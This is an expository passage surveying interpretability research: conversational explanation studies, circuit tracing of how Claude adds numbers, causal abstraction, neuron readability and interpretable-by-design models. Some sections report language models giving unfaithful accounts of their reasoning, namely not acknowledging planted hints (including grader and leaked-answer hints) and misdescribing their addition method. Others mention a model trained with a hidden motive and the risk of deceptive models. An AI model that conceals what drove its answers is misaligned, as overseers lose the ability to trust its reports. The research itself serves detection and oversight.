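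Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard where users click through charts and tables. Healthcare workers and graduate students in machine learning answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool, such as how many people the diabetes model had wrongly cleared. The table shows how many preferred the conversation on each point.

| The conversation was better for | Healthcare workers | Graduate students |
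|---|---|---|
| Ease of use | 82% | 85% |
| Confidence in their answers | 78% | 69% |
| Feeling that they answered quickly | 84% | 85% |
| Likelihood of future use | 73% | 54% |

Slack and colleagues report that people were also more effective with TalkToModel than with the dashboard. But users could look up the answer to every question with either tool. A doctor who uses such a model has the harder task of deciding whether to believe its prediction for the patient in front of her.

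### Do conversations lead to better decisions?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this harder task with 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning. Each person judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

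One group got only the advice. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores and counterfactuals. Two more groups got the same explanations by clicking on questions in a scripted chat. For one of these groups, the chat kept returning to the reasons they had given for their own first decision. The last group could type any question to a chat assistant built on the language model GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results.

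| Group | Correct final decisions | Switched to correct advice after a wrong first decision | Kept a correct first decision against wrong advice | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 minutes |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 minutes |
| Scripted chat about the user's own reasons | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 minutes |
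| Chat with a language model | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 minutes |

The differences in correct decisions are too small to be statistically significant. They are small because two effects roughly cancelled out, as the next two columns show. People with explanations seem to have accepted more good advice, though this was statistically clear only for the plain scripted chat. They also accepted much more bad advice, and this was clear for every group with explanations.

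Accepting wrong advice in this way is called over-reliance, and it was worst among people who chatted with the language model. They kept a correct first decision only 11% of the time, significantly less often than people with the dashboard, though He and colleagues did not show that they did worse than people with the scripted chats. The researchers added the language-model group later, outside their registered plan, so the result needs repeating.

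Explanations are supposed to help people tell good advice from bad, but in this experiment they mostly made people agree with the AI more. One could argue that more reliance was reasonable, since someone who always followed the AI would have been right more often than any of the groups. But people don't need explanations to follow advice every time.

People gave the scripted chats slightly higher ratings for understanding than the dashboard, but the differences were not significant. He and colleagues also asked people which three facts about the applicant mattered most and compared their answers with the SHAP ranking. By this measure, the language model group understood the AI significantly less well than the other groups with explanations. SHAP rankings have problems, but this group had access to the same rankings as the others and spent the longest time with them.

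He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have read an explanation think they understand more than they do. In support of this, people who thought they understood the AI better also tended to rely on it too much, though the experiment did not test the idea directly. In the apartment-price experiments, showing the formula no longer did harm when people made their own estimate first. In He and colleagues' experiment, everyone decided first, but explanations still made them more likely to give up a correct answer.

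A different design gives people a model they can beat. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, trained an explainable boosting machine on too little bicycle rental data, so some of its curves were plainly wrong, including one that showed demand rising in strong winds. The 42 participants saw the curves and practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. After each case, they learned the true number of rentals. During practice, one group could ask a chat assistant about the curves and the other could read a fixed set of questions and answers. Everyone then made predictions for new cases without either kind of help, and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

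Participants were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model by 121. The average error was 101 for the chat group and 98 for the group with fixed answers, which was not a significant difference. The groups also did about equally well on questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong. They answered only about a third of the questions about where it went wrong correctly, compared with the sixth expected from guessing.

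These results are preliminary, and 42 people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Participants also made little use of the help. Every group had both the help and feedback on practice cases, so the experiment can't show whether the curves, the feedback or common sense about cycling in the wind helped people beat the model. When trained on all the data, the same kind of model had an error of about 80 over the whole dataset, so for this problem more data would probably have helped more than any conversation.

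Kruschel and colleagues write that there is still little evidence that explanations help people find a model's errors and make better decisions. They cite a 2026 meta-analysis by Haag, among other work. TalkToModel's good ratings are consistent with this, because people can find a tool easy and helpful without making better decisions.

Barbu and colleagues also had people try their heart disease model through both a chat and a dashboard, which used the same explanation methods. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but discarded half of the responses because they showed signs of being AI-written or otherwise in bad faith. The remaining five people are too few for statistical analysis, but their mistakes are informative.

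Four of the five people correctly named the factor that had contributed most to one patient's prediction when they used the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across all patients, because the two charts were side by side. But when asked to describe the predictive model, one person named the language model that ran the chat. Someone who makes this mistake will judge the prediction by the language model's reputation.

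The participants rated the chat as easier and clearer than the dashboard, but their median trust ratings for the two were equal. All three who gave interviews wanted a single tool with both. Some of their complaints were unrelated to the choice between chat and dashboard. One participant pointed out that Estonian doctors measure cholesterol in different units from the ones on the screen, and that family doctors there have no access to one of the model's inputs.

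The chat's language model chooses which explanation to run but never receives the result, which the program displays in fixed wording. Barbu and colleagues designed it this way to keep patient data from the company that runs the language model. The design also prevents the language model from misreporting a result. It can still run the wrong explanation, and one participant noticed that she got a ranked table instead of a direct answer when she asked for the single most important factor.

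### Letting the model explain itself

In all these systems, the conversation is about a separate and much simpler model. Language models are black boxes too, but they can hold a conversation. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that people should use this ability to understand the models. In agentic interpretability, a language model explains itself over many turns, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help the user hasn't asked for. Kim and colleagues compare it to a good teacher, whose success depends on how much the student learns. They contrast agentic interpretability with inspective interpretability, in which researchers study a network's internal parts.

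Their examples are hypothetical. A chess program might use a strategic idea that no human player has thought of. A language model with the same skill could find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then give her puzzles just above her level until she understands the new idea. In another example, researchers switch off parts of a network while asking it what has changed, much as surgeons talk to awake patients during brain surgery.

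To check what a user has learned, Kim and colleagues suggest asking her to predict the model's behaviour in new cases. For example, if the topic is when the model refuses requests, she reads new requests and predicts which ones it will refuse. This resembles the simplicity score in the explanation game, except that it compares her predictions with the model itself rather than a simplified version. It is a good test of whether the conversation was useful, but it does not show that the explanation was faithful, because an account that gives the wrong reasons can still predict well, as with COMPAS.

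The main objection is that a fluent answer need not match the computation that produced the behaviour. Kim and colleagues concede much of this. They write, "Models do not know why they behave as they do," and compare models to native speakers who use grammar correctly but can't state its rules. They hope a user's questions could help uncover the reasons. They also accept that the method depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour if the model is deceptive, so they recommend inspective methods where safety is at stake.

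The loan experiment is another reason for caution, because people relied too much on the language model even though it was describing the results of standard explanation methods, which researchers could check. A model that describes itself has no such results to report unless someone inspects its workings. Adapting each answer to the user could increase overreliance, because the answers users find most convincing may not be the most accurate.

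The surgery example suggests a way to test such answers. Researchers who have switched off part of a network know what they changed, so they can check the model's account against it. They can also trace how a network computes something simple and then ask it how it got the result. When they did this for adding two numbers, the model's explanation did not match the trace.

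## How a language model adds two numbers, and how it says it does

The model in that experiment was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how it adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum, treating the problem as a number near 36 plus a number near 60 and arriving at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits, so a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

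When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn to add this way on paper, but the trace showed no carrying. The researchers also traced the 95 the model gave in this conversation, and it came from the same two routes.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate, and nothing forced its explanation to match its method. The explanation is easy to understand but not model-specific, because a model that did carry the 1 would probably have given the same explanation.

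### Tracing the sum

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and units called neurons process the information at each token. The numbers these parts produce as the model processes text are called activations. A single neuron often seems to respond to unrelated things, which makes neurons hard to interpret.

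Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce what the neurons do. It has 30 million units called features. Only a few are active at a time, and many respond to something recognisable. To see what a feature does in arithmetic, the researchers plotted its activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For example, a feature that responds to sums near 92 appears as a diagonal stripe.

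They traced each prompt in four steps:

1. They ran Claude on the prompt and recorded its activations.
2. They ran the replacement model on the same prompt, using Claude's attention patterns, and added a correction wherever the two models differed.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, in which points stand for features and arrows show how they affect one another.
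4. They removed the parts that mattered little and grouped related features by hand.

Nobody can interpret the corrections, so their size indicates how much the graph leaves unexplained.

Rudin's objection to substitute models applies here, because the graph describes the replacement model rather than Claude. Lindsey and colleagues accept this and treat each graph as a hypothesis, which they test by changing activations in Claude itself. For instance, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt suggested that Claude first identifies Texas and then the capital, but also goes directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento".

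The researchers also tested the last-digit route, which is active even in text with no explicit arithmetic. In a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, the model predicts the year 1995, in effect by adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, because 9 plus 9 ends in 8. This is good evidence that they had understood the feature, since a wrong interpretation would be unlikely to predict that year.

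Some of these tests are uninformative because the method holds some early activations at chosen values, which guarantees that certain effects will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even the graphs for those cases capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs also do not explain why attention moves information where it does. For example, when Claude finds the opposite of "small", a crucial step seems to happen through attention, and the graph does not show it.

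### Testing an algorithm inside a network

Replacing activations is useful without a replacement model too. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one input, replaces one activation with its value from another input, and measures the change in the output:

effect = d( M(x), M(x; h ← h′) )

Here M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, h is the chosen activation, h′ is the value of that activation for a different input x′, and d measures how much the two outputs differ. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". If putting an activation from the Rome sentence into the Paris sentence changes the answer from France to Italy, that activation affects which country the model names.

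Causal abstraction extends this to test a whole algorithm. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, researchers treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models and make matching replacements in each. If the outputs keep agreeing, that is evidence the algorithm describes what the network does. Karimi wanted researchers to group a network's many small steps into a few understandable variables, and they can use causal abstraction to check such a grouping.

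Two tiny invented networks each add three numbers, a, b and c. The proposed algorithm adds a and b first, then c.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| What the first unit holds | a + b | a |
| What the second unit holds | c | b + c |
| Output for 1, 2, 3 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| First unit's value for 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Output for 1, 2, 3 with that value in the first unit | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

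In the algorithm, replacing the running total of 3 with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. Only network A matches this. The two networks always give the same answers, so nobody could have distinguished them by looking only at their inputs and outputs.

Real networks rarely keep a quantity in one unit. Suppose the two units held a + b + 3c and a + b − c, and the output was their average. The output would still be a + b + c, but neither unit would hold the running total, a + b. It would equal one quarter of the first unit plus three quarters of the second. Researchers therefore have to look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a small trained network that followed a certain algorithm. Inspecting its weights did not reveal this, but a learned mapping could.

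*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) raises a serious objection to the search for a mapping. It proves that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can match any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

Another toy network shows how this can happen. It keeps a, b and c in three separate units and adds them at the end. The proposed algorithm finds the larger of a and b, then the smaller, and adds both to c. The network never compares any numbers, but the mapping between the network and the algorithm can. For the input 1, 2, 3, the mapping gives 2 as the larger number. A researcher replaces it with 5, the larger of the first two numbers in 4, 5, 6. The mapping translates this back into 1, 5, 3, and the network outputs 9. The algorithm also gives 5 + 1 + 3 = 9. The network would pass every test of this kind.

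The usual reply is to allow only linear mappings, which are weighted sums like the one above. A weighted sum can't pick out the larger of two numbers, so if a linear mapping finds the larger number, the network must have computed it. This reply assumes that networks store information linearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that without this assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Even when only linear mappings are allowed, the network with three separate units passes the test for adding a and b first, although it adds all three numbers at once.

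Another safeguard is to run the same analysis on cases where it should fail. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that many methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, much as Adebayo and colleagues did for heat maps. Lindsey and colleagues took the smaller precaution of labeling and grouping their features before measuring the effects of changing them.

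### Written reasoning and hidden hints

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text might be a better explanation than one the model gives afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. To test whether the written reasoning is faithful, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

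Models did poorly in early tests of whether they explain their answers accurately. In a 2023 experiment described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer in every worked example was the first option. Models picked up the pattern but generally gave other reasons for their choices. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints that changed their answers only 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

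In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Young added hints that pointed to wrong answers to 498 questions, and models changed their answers to match the hints 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained almost none of the difference.

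For these figures, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young also used a method that first searched for keywords, such as "professor", and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
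| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor is probably so large because the keyword search counts any mention, even if the model then presents the answer as the result of its own calculation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and updates to the model all contributed. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a faithfulness percentage without the details of the test.

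Many products show users only the final answer, which often doesn't mention the hint even when the reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints about 87.5% of the time in their reasoning but only 28.6% of the time in their answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are usually short, and the models weren't asked to explain how they reached them.

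Hint tests also cover only influences that researchers planted. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so researchers may have less reasoning to check in future.

### Training a model to describe its own workings

If ordinary training does not teach models to describe themselves accurately, researchers may be able to. Li and colleagues ran thousands of experiments on a model and trained a copy of it to predict the results, leaving the original unchanged. In one task, the copy had to predict how activation patching would affect the original's answer. In another, it had to predict how the original would answer a multiple-choice question after a hint was removed. The table shows how often the whole prediction was right when the original was Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

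| Which model made the predictions | Activation patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a different model, after training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| A copy of Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Training made a large difference. The untrained model predicted a change in only 8.6% of the hint questions, although the researchers had chosen questions so that the answer changed about half the time.

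The copy also did better than the different model. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that other models lack. But another of their tasks suggests that a similar model may do just as well as a copy. When they trained models to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, two closely related models matched its copy on the main score, with 77 out of 100 against the copy's 76. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74 at best. Closely related models have similar activations, which probably makes it easier for them to interpret each other's.

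*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) is more sceptical about introspection in general. It re-examines experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input predicted these labels as well or better, so the models could have done so without examining their activations.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment in which Claude models sometimes noticed that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. They added a comparison in which they used the prompt to push the model towards the concept and left its activations unchanged. The four open models they tested often reported tampering in this case too, so the models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the original Claude model, which is not available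 outside Anthropic.

Their standard for introspection, which requires the model to represent its own states as states, is stricter than an explanation needs. A user who wants to know whether a hint changed an answer only needs an accurate report. But their criticism still matters in practice, because a model that infers its own behaviour from the input will be right in typical cases and wrong when it does something odd, which is when people most want an explanation.

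Anthropic has also tried to translate activations directly into words. In its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one copy of Claude describes an activation in text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tested the method on a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Investigators who used the descriptions identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those who used other tools.

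The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, such as a phrase that never appeared in the conversation. Unlike errors about the conversation, errors about the model's reasoning are not easy to catch. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports the related problem that models answering questions about activations often give an answer even when their confidence is low.

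A description may also be accurate but concern information that the model never uses. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, distinguish correlational faithfulness, where the model's behaviour is consistent with the description, from causal faithfulness, where changing the description would change the behaviour to match. They trained a simulated agent to feed its own reports back into its memory and rely on them. A researcher could then change a report, for example about which room contained an object, and see whether the agent acted on the new version. Most explanations of language models can't pass this test because nothing in the model depends on them. Li and colleagues advise checking self-descriptions against experiments when the stakes are high.

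### How readable are ordinary neurons?

Lindsey and colleagues built a replacement model because neurons seemed unreadable. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was largely mistaken. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, and had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition.

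Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. He credits better tools and newer models for the difference. He thinks many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one thing and spread to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

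Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job and on whether weak activations are included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by his colleagues (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tests more precise claims on a different Qwen model. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. This task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. The researchers also switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This is stronger evidence because the descriptions had to stand in for the neurons.

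Anthropic published similar findings in November 2026 in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the Gospel of John. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent something related to the fact.

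Critics question how widely these results apply. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that how readable neurons seem depends on the texts used to test them, and that people most need explanations when a model behaves unexpectedly in new situations. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results hold for those companies' private models.

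Another difficulty is the number of neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations among most of the neurons, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. But this still left 320 active neurons in each layer for every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron in a large model has a clear function, a complete account of one answer would be far longer than the 56 plots of the pneumonia model.

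Readable neurons can be useful even if they don't fully explain the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

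### The price of leaving the model alone

None of these methods alters the model that people use, so its accuracy stays the same. Weight-sparse models, by contrast, are trained under constraints meant to make their circuits easier to find. Without those constraints, researchers have to do more work to study a model after training.

Roy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reverse engineering a network typically took many human hours and explained only a handful of neurons or circuits. Before Lindsey and colleagues could trace a commercial model, they had to train a replacement with 30 million features. Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, and to read it a person has to group its features and learn a fairly complex interface, so a refused loan applicant could not use it. Anthropic's text descriptions are easier to read, but they require training two copies of a language model and then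 generating hundreds of tokens for each activation, which takes too much compute to do for every token of a long conversation.

Some of this work may come to take less effort. AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits directly through a model's own neurons. This method avoids training a replacement model and removes the risk that a graph describes the replacement instead of the original.

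## Language models trained to be interpretable

Researchers who study an ordinary language model have to look for structure that nobody trained it to have. Two groups have tried to build such structure in during training. A group at OpenAI trained small models whose parts have so few connections that a person can trace how the models reach an answer. The other group built a much larger model, Steerling-8B, which splits the score of every word it produces into contributions from concepts, many of them named.

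### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to almost every channel that carries information between layers, so even a simple task can involve a huge number of connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which removes the corresponding connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They started with no forced zeros and gradually added more. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

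The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the right continuation after a variable's name is `.add` if the variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string.

For each task, a program searches for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can do the task on its own. It switches parts off by fixing their activity at its average, and learns which ones it can switch off without causing the network to make too many mistakes. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right continuation a probability of roughly 86%.

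This search tests whether the circuit is enough to do the task. The researchers also tested whether the model needs the circuit. When they switched off only the circuit, the model did the tasks much worse.

### How the model closes a string

A Python programmer can put text in single or double quotation marks but has to close it with the same kind. The circuit for this task works in three steps:

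1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the text.
3. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

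The whole circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so they also contribute to other tasks, but a person could check all 41.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket and averages the marks over the text so far. A high average means one list is inside another, so the model closes two brackets.

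Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so a long nested list looks less nested than a short flat one. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled the sparse model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list.

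These predictions are better evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram, because the researchers used the explanation to work out how the model would behave in new cases. The explanation is also causally grounded, though it explains only the model. But the researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

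### What sparsity costs

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. However, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as an ordinary model of the same ability.

If the total number of weights stays the same, adding more zeros makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. But so far, Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the leading models. They hope instead to build a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in ordinary models.

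They also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. One test used text that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of mark to "single" and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to predict a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

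The sparse model is still a substitute for the model it explains, but these tests change the original model, which ProPublica could not do with COMPAS. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important behaviour such as deception, because this would take less compute.

A small circuit for one task does not show that people can understand the rest of a sparse model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore studied single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a quotation mark".

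To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage, if restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%, and if the rule applied to no more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the nonzero weights had a rule that also held up reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15% |
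| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparsity made a large difference between them, but about nine in ten of the sparse model's remaining weights still had no reliable rule. The rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

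Researchers may be able to get small circuits without training a sparse model. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a way to replace a table of weights in an existing model with two tables of mostly zeros whose product is nearly the same as the original. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used to train their replacements, and it worked on one table of a model with 27 billion weights. When the researchers replaced all the main tables of the much smaller GPT-2 at once, the errors added up, and they had to retrain the remaining values. Because the new tables only approximate the old ones, a circuit found this way may differ slightly from what the original model does.

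### Steerling-8B's concept layer

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a different approach, which leaves most of the network as it is. The paper's model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion weights. Guide Labs built it, and all the results for it are the company's own. Steerling-8B fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, whereas most language models write one token at a time.

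Like the bird and X-ray classifiers, it has a layer of concepts just before the final step. The network summarises the text at each position as a list of numbers, h, and the layer splits h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k comes from 33,732 named concepts, u comes from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own, and ε is the remainder. The layer multiplies each concept's list of numbers by how active the concept is. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

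The final step gives every possible token y a score, and the model prefers tokens with high scores. Because this step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W(y) + u·W(y) + ε·W(y)

W(y) is the list of weights for token y. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might work for the word "risk" in an answer about investing.

| Source | Contribution to the score |
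|---|---|
| "Risk and Danger" | 1.8 |
| "Investing and Capital Markets" | 1.0 |
| Other named concepts | 0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | 4.0 |
| Remainder | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **8.0** |

If a user removes "Risk and Danger" and leaves the other rows unchanged, the score falls by exactly 1.8. In this example, concepts supply 7.0 of the 8.0 points, or 87.5%. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs reports an average of 87.6%, measured by the size of each part's contribution regardless of sign. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so the named concepts' share is smaller.

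### What the exact split proves

An exact split is not very impressive, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. The rows would have added up to 8.0 even if the company had used random concepts. The total is also the score the network would have given without a concept layer. If the layer had failed to detect that the text was about risk, the 1.8 points would have moved to the remainder and the model would have written the same word. In the strict bottlenecks for birds and knees, by contrast, the final step uses only the concept scores.

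The split is more informative if the remainder is small. To encourage this, the program randomly drops some of the remainder during training, so the model has to learn to predict words mainly from the concepts.

Guide Labs also tried removing the remainder in a smaller test model. That version predicted text much worse throughout training. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense where guessing gets 25%, it scored about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. The two versions were otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that requiring the concepts to account for everything lowers performance. The company kept the remainder for this reason.

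Another risk is leakage, in which the model's concept scores carry information other than the concepts they are named for. During most of training, the program often replaced these scores with the correct labels, which discourages leakage. A test model that used only its own scores from early on did just as well on ordinary tests of ability, but its concepts matched their names much less closely.

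### The network behind the concepts

The main objection to this design is that the network that detects concepts is still a black box. A user can learn that "Risk and Danger" raised the score of a word, but not why the network detected that concept. Guide Labs accepts this and says that its kind of interpretability does not make the whole model understandable.

In the company's own example, someone asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model warns against it. The concepts that contributed most to part of the answer include "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address". These describe what the answer is about, but a reply that recommended the stock might well use the same concepts, so the list does not explain why the model advised against it. The library consists mostly of topics, and explaining the model's reasoning would probably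 require other kinds of concepts.

The string circuit in a sparse model explains every step of its task, but both the task and the model are very small. Steerling-8B can give a partial explanation of anything it writes, and its concept layer adds only about 4% to the model's size.

Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. One uses Integrated Gradients to show which words in the question influenced the answer. This method did little better than guessing in earlier tests of what happens when an input changes. The company starts the calculation from a hidden token, a more sensible starting point than a blank one because hidden tokens appeared often in training. But the calculation also passes through mixtures of a hidden token and a real word, which never appeared in training. The other kind of explanation lists similar passages from the training data, which the company says need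 not have influenced the answer.

### Five conditions for interpretability

Guide Labs calls a model inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions. The third column compares them with the four demands.

| Condition | What it requires | Related demand |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output | Reflect the model |
| Agreement | The explanation correctly predicts the effect of a change | Reflect the model, rest on causes |
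| Validity | The change is of a kind the model met in training | Rest on causes |
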